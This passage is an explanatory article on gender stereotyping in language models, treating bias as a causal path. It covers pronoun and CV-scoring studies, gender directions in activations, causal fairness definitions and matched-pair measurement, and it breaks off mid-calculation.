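# Gender stereotyping in language models as a causal link, and how it is removed

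## What a gender stereotype is inside a language model

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word is, given some text. Chatbots, translation systems and many CV-screening tools run on such models. Engineers set a model's internal numbers, called parameters, by training it on large amounts of human writing. That writing links some jobs, hobbies and traits with women and others with men, and the trained model reproduces many of these links. Researchers call this gender bias or gender stereotyping. They studied it first in the word vectors that came before today's models, and later in the models themselves.

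Since about 2020, some of this research has treated a stereotype as an unwanted causal path inside the model that runs through a pattern of numbers that varies with gender. A word that doesn't state a gender, such as "nurse", may activate this pattern and lead the model to produce "she". When the input gives good evidence of a person's gender, the pattern may also change an output that gender should not affect, such as a job applicant's score. Most of the experiments use English text, two genders, and open models (whose parameters anyone can download) with up to about 13 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

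### A pronoun and a CV

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, the unfinished sentence "The nurse said that ___". The model assigned a probability of about 22.4% to "she" as the next word and about 3.1% to "he". When "man" replaced "nurse", "he" rose to 31.5% and "she" fell to 2.4%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" went from 0.14 to about 13. Preferring "he" after "man" is ordinary competence in English, because the word specifies gender. Nothing in the nurse sentence does, so the preference for "she" can only come from what the training text associates with nurses.

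A model can also continue the sentence with "they". When Vig and colleagues put many professions into the same sentence, the probability of "they" in a very small version of GPT-2 stayed between 0.2% and 4.2%, while "he" ranged from 1.1% to 31.8%. Some of that "they" was plural, as when an accountant says that "they", meaning other people, need to pay taxes. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (Shan, Diana and Zhou, 2025) tested 22 models and left singular "they" out of its stereotype scores, because most models now produce it so often that it would have skewed the results. Comparing only "he" with "she" therefore captures less of a recent model's behavior than it did of GPT-2's.

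The other running example is a CV that receives a different score when only the applicant's name changes. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) converted 60 real, anonymised CVs into the standard Japanese format and asked five models to rate the candidates from 1 to 10. They submitted each CV under twelve male and twelve female given names, keeping the surname Sato and all qualifications the same. CVs with female names scored 0.162 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.121 to 0.203). The gap was clearest in GPT-4o and was not statistically significant in Llama 3.3 70B. Deleting the name from the prompt removed nearly all of the effect, so gender affected the scores mainly through the name.

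Small differences in score can matter because hiring often uses a cutoff. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious CVs from 0 to 100 and found that it scored women 0.452 points higher than men. If everyone who scored 80 or more were hired, white women would be 1.4 percentage points more likely to be hired than comparable white men, and Black men 1.4 points less likely.

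Tests find gender bias in language models much more consistently than they find it favouring the same gender. Wilson and Caliskan of the University of Washington reported in 2024 that three models used for ranking CVs favoured female-associated names in only 11% of cases. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) found that models from around 2023, given the same CVs, rated women as more qualified and chose to hire them more often, but most of the models proposed lower pay for them. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five models matched male and female versions of 2,484 CVs, and the salary estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. Those versions differed in more than the name, since the men's used words like "decisive" and the women's used words like "empathetic". When Keita and colleagues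 held the wording fixed on a sample of 300 CVs, the name, title and pronouns alone still raised the male estimate in three of four models under one prompt, but in only one of four under another.

It is unclear why several models score women higher. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, suspect that the cause lies in the later stages of training, when developers try to correct such biases and may overcorrect. A higher score for women is hardly a traditional stereotype, but it has the same causal form, because the name conveys gender to the model, and gender changes a score that is supposed to depend on qualifications.

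### How a model carries gender from one word to another

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the small version of GPT-2 and 48 in the largest. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. Activations depend on the input, unlike the model's parameters, which stay fixed after training.

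Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions: a head working at one token can draw on the vectors of that token and of all earlier ones. A feed-forward layer transforms the vector of each token separately. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers outside the field, the feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a model's parameters. Both kinds of component add their output to the existing vector and leave the rest of it in place. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the step as

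$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^{l}$ is the vector of token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is what the attention heads add and $f_i^{l}$ is what the feed-forward layer adds. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

In "The nurse said that ___", the model predicts the pronoun from the final token, "that". Only attention can carry what the model associates with "nurse" two words to the right, where it can influence the pronoun. In *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024) found that in two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the components that mattered most for the gap between "he" and "she" were early feed-forward layers at the occupation word and late attention at the last word of the sentence.

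A neuron is a single number within an activation vector, usually one from the middle of a feed-forward layer. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) points out that models tend to spread a concept, such as gender, over many neurons, and that one neuron may take part in several concepts. Researchers therefore also look for directions. A vector of a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a weighted mixture of all the neurons. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) describes the standard way to find a gender direction, which is to average the activations over texts about men and over texts about women, then subtract one average from the other.

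$$d = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{male}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{female})$$

Projecting a new activation onto $d$ then gives a single number, which is high for text that resembles the male examples and low for text that resembles the female ones.

A sparse autoencoder gives a finer breakdown of the activations. It is a separate, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a long list. Many of these features respond to something a person can recognise, such as female first names. A gender representation is any pattern in the activations that varies with gender and can affect the output. It may be a set of neurons, a direction or a group of features.

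### Factual gender and stereotyped cues

Deleting every such pattern would damage the model. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) lists uses that depend on gender information. A chatbot should use the pronouns a user has stated. A model must distinguish women from men to answer that Maria Skłodowska-Curie was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize. Translation constantly requires gender, because English "the doctor" becomes "der Arzt" in German for a man and "die Ärztin" for a woman. When an English sentence about a salesperson gives no hint of gender, the model still has to choose "der" or "die" in German, and it may have little but a stereotype to base that choice on.

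The useful cases differ from the harmful ones in where the gender comes from. Factual gender is gender that a word or its context states or entails, as with "king", "woman" or a person's stated pronouns. A stereotyped cue is a word that states no gender but that people associate with one, such as "nurse" or "engineer". Limisiewicz and colleagues want a model to give "he" a high probability after "The king laughed because", but to give the possible pronouns equal probabilities after "The salesperson laughed because". Whether equal probabilities are the right target is disputed.

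Most of the research uses occupations, partly because rated lists of them already existed, but many other cues are stereotyped too. The test material in *Guilt by Association* (2026) includes cosmetics and hardware stores, ballet and boxing, and sentences as simple as one in which "someone" walks past a shop.

Limisiewicz and colleagues also measured how strongly each source of gender drives the pronoun. They used professions that human annotators had rated twice between −1 (female) and 1 (male), once for factual gender and once for stereotype, and fitted a straight-line relation:

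$$P(\text{he}) - P(\text{she}) = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b$$

Here $x_s$ is the stereotype rating, $x_f$ is the factual rating, and $b$ is the lead that "he" has when both ratings are zero. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, $a_s$ was 0.234, $a_f$ was 0.311 and $b$ was 0.090. Changing a word's stereotype rating from neutral to fully male therefore widens the lead of "he" by about 23 percentage points, compared with 31 points for the same change in its factual rating. The two effects are close in size, even though only the factual rating carries real information about the person.

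Names fall between the two categories. A first name does not entail a gender, but it can be strong evidence of one, and Hoffstedde and colleagues chose names whose ending and final character mark them as male or female in Japanese birth data. It would be odd to fault a model for taking "Honoka" as a woman's name. The unwanted step in the CV example comes later, when the model goes from gender to score. In the nurse example, it is the earlier step from occupation to gender, because using "she" for someone the model represents as female is correct grammar.

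Factual gender and a stereotype can also conflict within one text. Trinley and colleagues studied passages that give a technician the pronoun "they", then mention a customer with the pronoun "she", and then require the model to pick a pronoun for the technician. People almost never get this wrong. In earlier work by Gautam and colleagues (2024), a single sentence about another person lowered the models' accuracy by 34%. Trinley and colleagues traced the errors to competition among the stated pronoun, the stereotype of the occupation and the most recently mentioned pronoun. In six open models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, the part of the activations that linked the technician to the stated pronoun overlapped with the part that carried the stereotype. The models do not appear to store factual gender and stereotypes separately, and any attempt to remove one while keeping the other must account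 for this overlap.

### From association to cause

The idea of a gender direction is older than today's language models. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, examined word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Their main embedding came from Google News and had 300 dimensions. Simple arithmetic on these vectors solves analogies. For example, the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between "king" and "queen", and also to the difference between "computer programmer" and "homemaker".

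Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations along the line from "she" to "he". Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the female end, and maestro, skipper and protege were at the male end. Crowd workers in the United States confirmed that such placements matched common stereotypes. Bolukbasi and colleagues also separated words that are gendered by definition, like "brother" and "businesswoman", from words that should be neutral. They set two goals that later researchers adopted. Neutral words such as "nurse" should be equally far from "he" and "she", and definitional links, such as the one between "man" and "father", should be preserved.

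These were measurements of association. An embedding produces no sentences or scores of its own, so the harm depended on how another program used it. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagined a search engine that ranks a computer science student's page higher when the name on it is John than when it is Mary. A language model computes the pronoun or the score itself, so one can ask which of its internal quantities produced the result.

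Finding gender in a model's activations does not show that the model uses it to score a CV. Suppose a classifier can tell from the activations, with near-perfect accuracy, whether a CV belongs to a woman. The model may carry that information because it would need it to write "she has ten years of experience" in a summary, without using it to calculate the score. Vig and colleagues point out that a representation can contain information by coincidence, without the model using it. A direction computed from average activations has a related weakness. If the texts about women in the sample mention hospitals more often, the direction will partly track hospitals, and a score that varies along it may be responding to the subject matter rather than gender.

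To show that gender affects a model's output, one has to change the gender, hold everything else fixed and see whether the output changes. Vig and colleagues note that the same sentence can be run through a language model twice, once as it stands and once with the change. Medicine can only measure such effects on average, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Replacing "nurse" with "man" is an experiment of this kind. It establishes that the word affects the pronoun, but the two words differ in more than gender, and the swap doesn't show which activations carried the effect. Identifying them requires changes inside the model as well as in the text.

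## Deciding which effects of gender are unwanted

An intervention, which changes one thing in a text or a model and holds the rest fixed, can show that gender affects the output but not that the effect is wrong. Researchers call a causal path unwanted when it runs through the gender representation to an output that, by a stated standard, gender should not affect. That standard has to come from outside the model, for example from employment law, grammar or a developer's policy, so two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a model is biased.

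### Two causal graphs

A causal graph is a drawing of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from A to B means that changing A can change B even when B's other causes stay the same. The CV example has this graph:

$$\text{applicant's name} \rightarrow \text{gender representation} \rightarrow \text{score}$$

The unwanted arrow is the one into the score. The arrow from the name to the gender representation is useful, because the model needs it to choose pronouns in a summary of the same CV. The nurse example has a graph of the same shape:

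$$\text{"nurse"} \rightarrow \text{gender representation} \rightarrow \text{"she"}$$

Here the unwanted arrow is the one out of "nurse", since the arrow into the pronoun is ordinary grammar.

A change that fixes one example can therefore make the other worse. If names no longer activated the gender representation, the model might give equal scores, but it would have to guess the pronouns in its summaries. If the gender representation no longer affected pronouns, it would stop leading the model from "nurse" to "she", but also from "king" to "he".

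Both graphs also leave out routes that bypass the gender representation. A name can suggest age, class or ethnicity as well as gender, and any of these might change the score. "Nurse" might raise the probability of "she" because the two words often occur close together in the training text, without involving a general representation of gender. A method that acts only on the gender representation does not affect these routes.

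### Direct and indirect effects

The standard way to tell one route from another comes from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). Pearl took as a guide a 1996 ruling by a US appeals court. The court asked whether an employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same". To make this exact, let $x^*$ stand for male and $x$ for female, let $Y$ be the hiring decision, and let $Z$ be the applicant's qualifications. $Z_x$ is then the set of qualifications the same person would have had as a woman. Averaged over applicants, the three effects are

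$$\text{total} = E[Y_x] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$

$$\text{direct} = E[Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$

$$\text{indirect} = E[Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$

The direct effect is how much men's chance of being hired would change if employers treated their applications as though women had sent them, with the same qualifications. The indirect effect is how much it would change if employers still treated the applicants as men, but the men had the qualifications they would have had as women. In a small example from *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020), male candidates have a 9 in 12 chance of being hired. The chance falls to 8 in 12 if the employer sees them as women but their education and hobbies stay the same, so the direct effect of being female is −1/12.

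The direct and indirect effects do not always add up to the total effect. Pearl describes a drug that works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug. If aspirin alone does nothing for this patient, the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the treatment works. Similarly, a CV score might fall only when a female name and a career break occur together, in which case no single path would account for the loss.

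Studies of language models use these formulas with a different intermediate variable. Pearl's is qualifications, which an employer is allowed to consider, so the discrimination lies in the direct effect. Researchers who look inside a model usually choose its representation of gender as the intermediate variable. The indirect effect then passes through gender, and in the CV example this is the effect they want to remove.

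### Which paths are legitimate

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a test that counts every path. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group:

$$P(D_{a} = d \mid x, a) = P(D_{a'} = d \mid x, a)$$

Here $a$ is the person's actual value of the protected attribute, such as gender, $a'$ is any other value, and $x$ is everything else on record about the person. $D_a$ and $D_{a'}$ are the decisions that would follow under each value, and the equation must hold for every possible decision $d$. To apply the test, one first uses the record to infer the background facts, which are those that nothing else in the graph causes. One then changes $a$ to $a'$, recomputes everything the attribute influences, and checks whether the decision has changed.

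One of their examples shows why hiding the attribute is not enough. An insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they are no more likely than anyone else to drive aggressively or have accidents. If the insurer looks only at car color, it overcharges them. In a linear model, the overcharge disappears once the insurer includes race.

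The test is so demanding that even perfectly accurate predictions can fail it. If prejudiced employers keep members of some group out of work, and these people default on loans more often as a result, then group membership affects a lender's predictions even when they are all correct. Kusner and colleagues also take the list of protected attributes as given. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that the test further requires a decision about which counterfactual worlds to consider. For a woman with a three-year career break, someone must decide whether she would have taken the break if she had been a man, because this changes the CV that the test compares with hers.

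Many people regard some effects of gender as acceptable, and the usual example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Within departments the gap vanished, because women applied more often to departments with more applicants per place. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, call department choice a resolving variable, meaning one that gender influences "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory". Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, also treat the effect through department choice as fair. They define a decision as fair if changing the person's gender along only the unfair paths would not change the decision. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) notes that this definition becomes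 counterfactual fairness when every path counts as unfair.

A causal graph does not show which paths are unfair. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, call that question a "domain specific issue" and give the example of a physical fitness test. An employer may have good reason to use one when hiring construction workers, but not when hiring accountants. The path from gender through the test result to the job is the same in both cases, but it is discriminatory only when hiring accountants.

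Kilbertus and colleagues describe two starting points for deciding which paths from gender to the decision are acceptable. A skeptic suspects every path unless a resolving variable justifies it, while a benevolent observer accepts every path unless it runs through a proxy, such as a name. Suppose the gendered wording in the CVs from the study by Keita and colleagues raises the men's salary estimates. The skeptic objects until someone shows that the wording measures skill at the job, but the benevolent observer objects only if someone classes it as a proxy.

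Comparing hiring rates is no substitute for deciding which effects of gender are unwanted. Nabi and Shpitser invented a dataset in which an employer favors men, and nearly all applicants with a criminal conviction are men. The employer hires 5.95% of applicants with a conviction and 5.15% of those without one, so a conviction seems to make little difference. If convictions were assigned at random, the rates would be 3.5% and 12.5%. Kilbertus and colleagues proved more generally that no criterion based only on observed frequencies can always determine whether a decision depends on gender along an unjustified path.

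They also show that cutting a path may require a system to read gender cues. Let $P$ be a proxy such as a name, and let $X$ be a feature that the proxy influences with strength $\beta$, say an earlier interviewer's rating. A linear predictor computes

$$R = \lambda_P P + \lambda_X X$$

Raising the name variable $P$ by one unit changes $R$ by $\lambda_P$ directly and by $\lambda_X \beta$ through the rating $X$. These effects cancel when $\lambda_P = -\lambda_X \beta$, so the predictor has to use the name to subtract the name's influence on the rating. If it ignores the name but uses the rating, the bias stays. Making gender unreadable and making a decision independent of gender are therefore different goals, even in a model with two inputs.

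### A condition for the inside of a model

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, apply this reasoning to the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a language model. They define bias mitigation as reducing a feature's influence only where the feature is causally irrelevant. For a feature $f$ and a task $T$, the indirect effect should satisfy

$$IE(T, f) = 0 \quad \text{when } f \text{ is causally irrelevant to } T$$

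$$IE(T, f) \neq 0 \quad \text{when } f \text{ is causally relevant to } T$$

They measure the effect by setting the feature to zero and comparing the log-probability of the first token $y$ of the model's answer:

$$IE(T, f) = \log p(y \mid f) - \log p(y \mid do(f = 0))$$

Shan and Mueller treat gender as relevant to matching names with genders and irrelevant to matching professions with genders. Their experiments test how far one can remove gender's effect on the profession task while keeping its effect on the name task.

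Deciding whether gender is "relevant" is a value judgement, because "relevant" has to mean that gender is a proper reason for the answer. If it meant only that the feature changes the model's output, every biased feature would count as relevant. It also can't mean that gender affects the outcome in the real world, since gender may well affect loan defaults through other people's prejudice. The table shows the condition applied to five prompts.

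| Prompt | Should the gender representation affect the answer? |
|---|---|
| "The king laughed because ___" | Yes. "King" states the gender, and the pronoun should agree with it. |
| "The nurse said that ___" | No. Nothing in the sentence states a gender. |
| "Maria earns $4,000 a month and owes $9,000. Should the bank lend her $5,000?" | No, if the standard is equal treatment of borrowers. |
| "Could pregnancy explain this woman's abdominal pain?" | Yes. The answer depends on the patient's body, and "woman" is evidence about it. |
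| "Are most nurses in the United States women?" | Yes. Gender is the subject of the question. |

Whether an effect of gender is unwanted depends on the prompt. If the prompt doesn't indicate a nurse's gender, the model's guess should not affect the next pronoun. After "The nurse put on his coat", the context states a gender, so the same gender representation should affect the next pronoun. Permanently switching off a feature affects every prompt, so it can remove the unwanted effects and keep the wanted ones only if the model uses different features for stated and guessed gender.

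In the medical case, gender can have both relevant and irrelevant effects on the same answer. It helps predict whether pregnancy is possible, though imperfectly, because some trans men can become pregnant and many women can't. It should not affect how much weight the model gives the patient's account of the pain.

Meeting the condition also doesn't determine which pronoun the model will produce. Llama 2 favors "he" even after a profession rated as neutral, and it could still do so if every effect of "nurse" or "engineer" on the gender representation were removed. Judging the pronouns themselves requires a target for them.

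### Equal odds, labour statistics, people or "they"

Counting only "she" and "he", GPT-2 gave "she" a probability of 88% and "he" 12% in the nurse sentence. Vig and colleagues treat equal probabilities as the mark of an unbiased model, and by that standard GPT-2 is heavily stereotyped. But its prediction is almost exactly right when compared with US labour statistics. In *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs*, Chen, C R and colleagues (2022, later revised) selected twenty of the most female-dominated occupations in US data for 2021, and women held 89.2% of those jobs on average.

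Shan and Mueller measure such distances with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's distribution $P$ matches the reference distribution $R$:

$$KL(P \| R) = \sum_{c} P(c) \log \frac{P(c)}{R(c)}$$

Using natural logarithms, GPT-2's pronoun probabilities are 0.32 away from equal odds and 0.001 away from the labour average. GPT-2 also fails if the target is "they", because it gave that word little probability after any profession.

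The conflict also appears in newer models. Chen and colleagues tested ten open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024. When asked directly for the gender of someone in a female-dominated job, the models put 54.1% to 85.7% of the probability on female answers. All ten are therefore stereotyped if the target is equal odds, but they also fell short of the labour average of 89.2%. Moving them closer to equal odds would move them further from the labour statistics. Chen and colleagues deliberately don't define the ideal behaviour, so that others can use their test with different targets.

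Giving "he" and "she" equal odds suits a case where the model knows nothing about the person and a guess could do harm. But if nine in ten nurses are women, a model that writes "he" half the time will often be wrong about real nurses. Matching the odds to labour statistics reduces that error on average, but the statistics describe one country in one year, and the model may be writing for readers elsewhere. Even if the model gives "she" a matching probability of 88%, a program that always picks the more probable pronoun will write "she" for every nurse.

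Shan and Mueller use both targets in one study. They compare the genders a model assigns to professions with an equal split, and the education levels it assigns with US labour statistics. This choice is easy to defend because a job may require a degree but almost never requires a particular gender.

Another option is to compare models with people, as *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) does. The study asked six commercial models to play a job interviewer who had just decided to hire "Candidate A". The prompt described the candidate only by sex, and the models rated the candidate on a 100-item personality questionnaire. Its Emotionality scale covers fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality. The paper measures the gap between women and men with Cohen's $d$, the difference between their average ratings divided by the average of the two standard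 deviations. In surveys from 48 countries, women rate themselves higher on this scale than men do, with a $d$ of 0.41 in South Korea and 0.98 in the United States.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted in Korean, produced a $d$ of 0.64, which exaggerates the Korean difference by more than half and understates the American one by about a third. If the target is no difference, the whole 0.64 is bias. The assessment of Claude Opus 4.5 depends less on the target, because its $d$ of 2.04 in Korean is far above the highest national figure, 1.19 in Argentina. HyperCLOVA X, a Korean model, scored 0.16 in Korean. Choi and colleagues classify it as suppressing the human pattern, but someone who wants equal ratings would rank it among the better results.

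The human figures come from people describing themselves, whereas the models were describing a stranger. Choi and colleagues therefore compare only the size of the gaps and don't claim that both measure the same thing. Human averages are also a poor standard for hiring, because a model held to them could rate a woman as more anxious than a man when it knows nothing else about either.

Using "they" avoids guessing a gender, so it is a reasonable choice for a single English sentence about an unknown nurse. It is the wrong word for someone who has stated "she", and it doesn't help with translating "the doctor" into German, which requires a gendered noun. Chen and colleagues count "they" in the same category as explicitly non-binary answers, so a high score may mean either that a model avoids guessing or that it recognises non-binary people.

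No single target suits all of these outputs. Equal treatment is an established standard for CV scores and loans, and it sets the target there. When a model chooses a pronoun without evidence of the person's gender, the best target depends on the purpose of the text, and a claim to have reduced bias means little unless researchers state which target they used.

### Whether gender can be changed on its own

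Every definition so far assumes that one can change gender without changing anything else. American law relies on a similar idea. In a 2020 ruling on sex discrimination, the Supreme Court said its test was to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that sex cannot be isolated in this way. Causal graphs assume modularity, meaning each arrow is a separate mechanism that could be altered without disturbing the others. In their first example, a graph shows being Catholic as a cause of attending Sunday Mass. Modularity would then imply that if all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, Catholicism would keep its meaning and all its other effects. That is implausible, because Mass is part of what Catholicism is. A cause comes before its effect, but the parts of a thing make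 it up at the same moment, as hydrogen and oxygen make up water.

They make the same argument about Berkeley. The usual graph has one arrow from sex to department choice and another from sex to admission. They hold that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means as a social status. Switching an applicant's sex while holding the department fixed therefore changes only part of that status, and excusing the path through department choice sets aside part of the problem the study was meant to examine.

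Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, made a related argument about race that applies to sex with some changes. The argument is that swapping the names on CVs reduces a social category to its signs. Kohler-Hausmann calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes an action and judges it. A causal effect alone can't establish discrimination, because the judgement depends on what the category means in a society and on what is fair in the setting.

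Defenders of causal methods have tried to say more exactly what an experiment changes. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* describes two earlier proposals. Greiner and Rubin (2011) hold that the experiment changes the decision-maker's perception of race. Sen and Wasow (2016) treat race as a cluster of components, some of which an experimenter can change. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) call the perception view predominant in causal research. That view fits language models well, since a model receives only signs of an applicant's race or gender.

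Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, argue that social categories can be causes even though they have parts. They compare race, and by extension gender, to a color. A bird trained to peck at red objects pecks at a crimson one because it is crimson, and also because it is red. Redness causes the pecking even though nobody can change it without changing the shade. An alignment is a rule that maps the detailed variables (crimson, scarlet) to the general one (red). Any model can be aligned with any other, so alignment alone is a weak constraint. Mossé and colleagues therefore add causal consistency, which requires interventions at the two levels to have matching results. Someone must still make a value judgement about which attributes make up gender and which merely accompany it.

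Part of the modularity objection does not apply to language models. A model's gender representation consists of numbers, and a researcher can overwrite them without changing any other number in that layer. The causal arrows inside the model are arithmetic operations, so a researcher can alter a single operation and know exactly what else has changed, which would be impossible in an experiment on Berkeley's applicants.

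What a gender direction represents is still open to dispute. Along with pronouns, it may encode associations with engineering, childcare and words like "empathetic". If researchers leave these associations in, overwriting the direction changes more than the applicant's gender. Removing them assumes that they aren't part of gender, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann contest.

Mossé and colleagues also describe a looser form of causal consistency, which suggests changing the applicant's gender in several ways, through the name, title, pronouns and internal direction, and comparing how much the score moves. If it moves by about the same amount each time, it makes sense to speak of one effect of gender. The salary results of Keita and colleagues give reason to doubt that there is one effect, because the gap in favor of men was less consistent once they held the wording fixed. For some models, the conclusion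 about gender's effect therefore depends on whether the wording counts as part of gender. The same uncertainty applies to audits that overwrite the gender representation and require the score to stay the same.

Most of these experiments also give gender only two values. Vig and colleagues call this a shortcoming of their datasets, and Shan and Mueller say that their categories simplify human identity to keep the experiments tractable. This affects what the methods can detect. Subtracting an average for women from an average for men produces a single line, and texts about non-binary people need not fall at any particular point on it. The midpoint may equally represent a text that gives no information about gender. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, models without instruction tuning (the later training that teaches a model to follow requests) gave almost no probability to non-binary answers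 when asked directly about gender. A model could give "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse" and still fail to write "they" for a nurse who has asked for it.

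## Measuring the effect by changing the text

The simplest way to measure an unwanted effect of gender is to change the text and leave the model unchanged. A researcher writes two texts that differ only in gender, or only in a stereotyped cue, runs both through the model, and compares the resulting probabilities or scores. Any single sentence may give an odd result, so the researcher repeats the comparison with many sentence templates and averages the results. The method doesn't require access to the model's activations, so outsiders can use it to audit commercial models.

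### Matched pairs

Economists had already tested employers this way. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent out fictitious CVs that differed only in the name, and those with White-sounding names received more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) calls the experiment a classic.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, applied the idea to language software. They defined bias as the average difference in score across a set $D$ of matched pairs, where $a$ and $b$ are the two members of a pair and $s$ is the score the model gives:

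$$B_s(D) = E_{(a,b) \in D}\,[\,s(a) - s(b)\,]$$

One of their pairs was "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". The score was the natural logarithm of the probability of "doctor" given the words before it, which was −9.72 after "He is a" and −9.77 after "She is a". The difference of 0.05 means "doctor" was about 5% more probable after "he". "Nurse" was about 2% more probable after "she". These two differences have opposite signs and would partly cancel in an average, so Lu and colleagues averaged the absolute values across occupations.

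Qian, Muaz and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*, measured the effect in both directions. One set of templates starts with a gendered word, as in "He is a ___", and compares the probabilities of occupations. This resembles the CV example, where a known gender affects a judgement about work. The other set starts with an occupation, as in "The doctor is a ___", and compares gendered words such as "woman" and "man", which is closer to the nurse example. For a set $O$ of occupations and $G$ pairs of gendered words $f_i$ and $m_i$, the score for the second set is

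$$CB|o = \frac{1}{|O|\,G} \sum_{o \in O} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \left| \log \frac{p(f_i \mid o)}{p(m_i \mid o)} \right|$$

A small model trained on *Daily Mail* articles scored 1.447, so one word in each pair was typically about four times as probable as the other. Qian and colleagues warn that this score also depends on how common male and female words are in general. A model that made "man" four times as probable as "woman" after every occupation would score 1.39, even though the ratio would be the same for nurses and engineers.

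### The nurse example in full

Vig and colleagues start from a ratio $y$, the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it. For GPT-2 and the nurse sentence, this was 3.1/22.4, or about 0.14, and with "man" in place of "nurse" it was 31.5/2.4, or about 13.1. The total effect is the change in the ratio divided by its original value:

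$$TE = \frac{y(\text{man})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1 = \frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6$$

For occupations that people associate with men, Vig and colleagues replaced the occupation with "woman" and measured the ratio of the probability of "she" to that of "he". They combined 17 templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 sentences, but excluded words that are gendered by definition, such as "actress", when calculating the effect. The average effect was 112 in the small version of GPT-2 and 225 in the largest. It was only 0.12 in a copy of the small version with random parameters, so nearly all of the effect comes from training.

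The total effect is a poor measure of stereotyping by itself, because it also counts the correct use of factual gender. Suppose a model gave "he" and "she" equal probability after "the nurse" and still preferred "he" after "the man" by 13.1 to 1. Its total effect would be

$$TE = \frac{13.1}{1} - 1 = 12.1$$

A worse model could have a lower total effect. If a model kept GPT-2's stereotype about nurses but no longer preferred "he" after "the man", its total effect would be 1/0.14 − 1, or about 6.1. Trying to reduce the total effect to zero would therefore reward the model for ignoring the word "man".

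The total effect also depends on the template. Across the 17 templates, the ratio of "he" to "she" after "man" ranged from 3.0 to 55.4. Even with a perfectly balanced prediction for "nurse", the total effect would range from 2.0 to 54.4, depending only on whether the template used "said that", "ran because", or another phrase. Vig and colleagues mainly divided the total effect into direct and indirect effects to find which components carry gender information. The ratio for "nurse" alone is more informative for judging the stereotype itself.

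### Separating stereotypes from factual gender

The total effect mixes the influence of stereotype with that of factual gender. *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2023) separates them with a regression that has one coefficient for stereotype ($a_s$), another for factual gender ($a_f$) and a constant for the general lean towards "he" ($b$). The paper first applied this regression to the original LLaMA models.

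"Lifeguard" has a factual rating $x_f$ of 0 and a stereotype rating $x_s$ of 0.6. For the LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, the three numbers were 0.235, 0.320 and 0.072, so the predicted lead $y$ of "he" over "she" is

$$y = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b = 0.235 \times 0.6 + 0.320 \times 0 + 0.072 = 0.213$$

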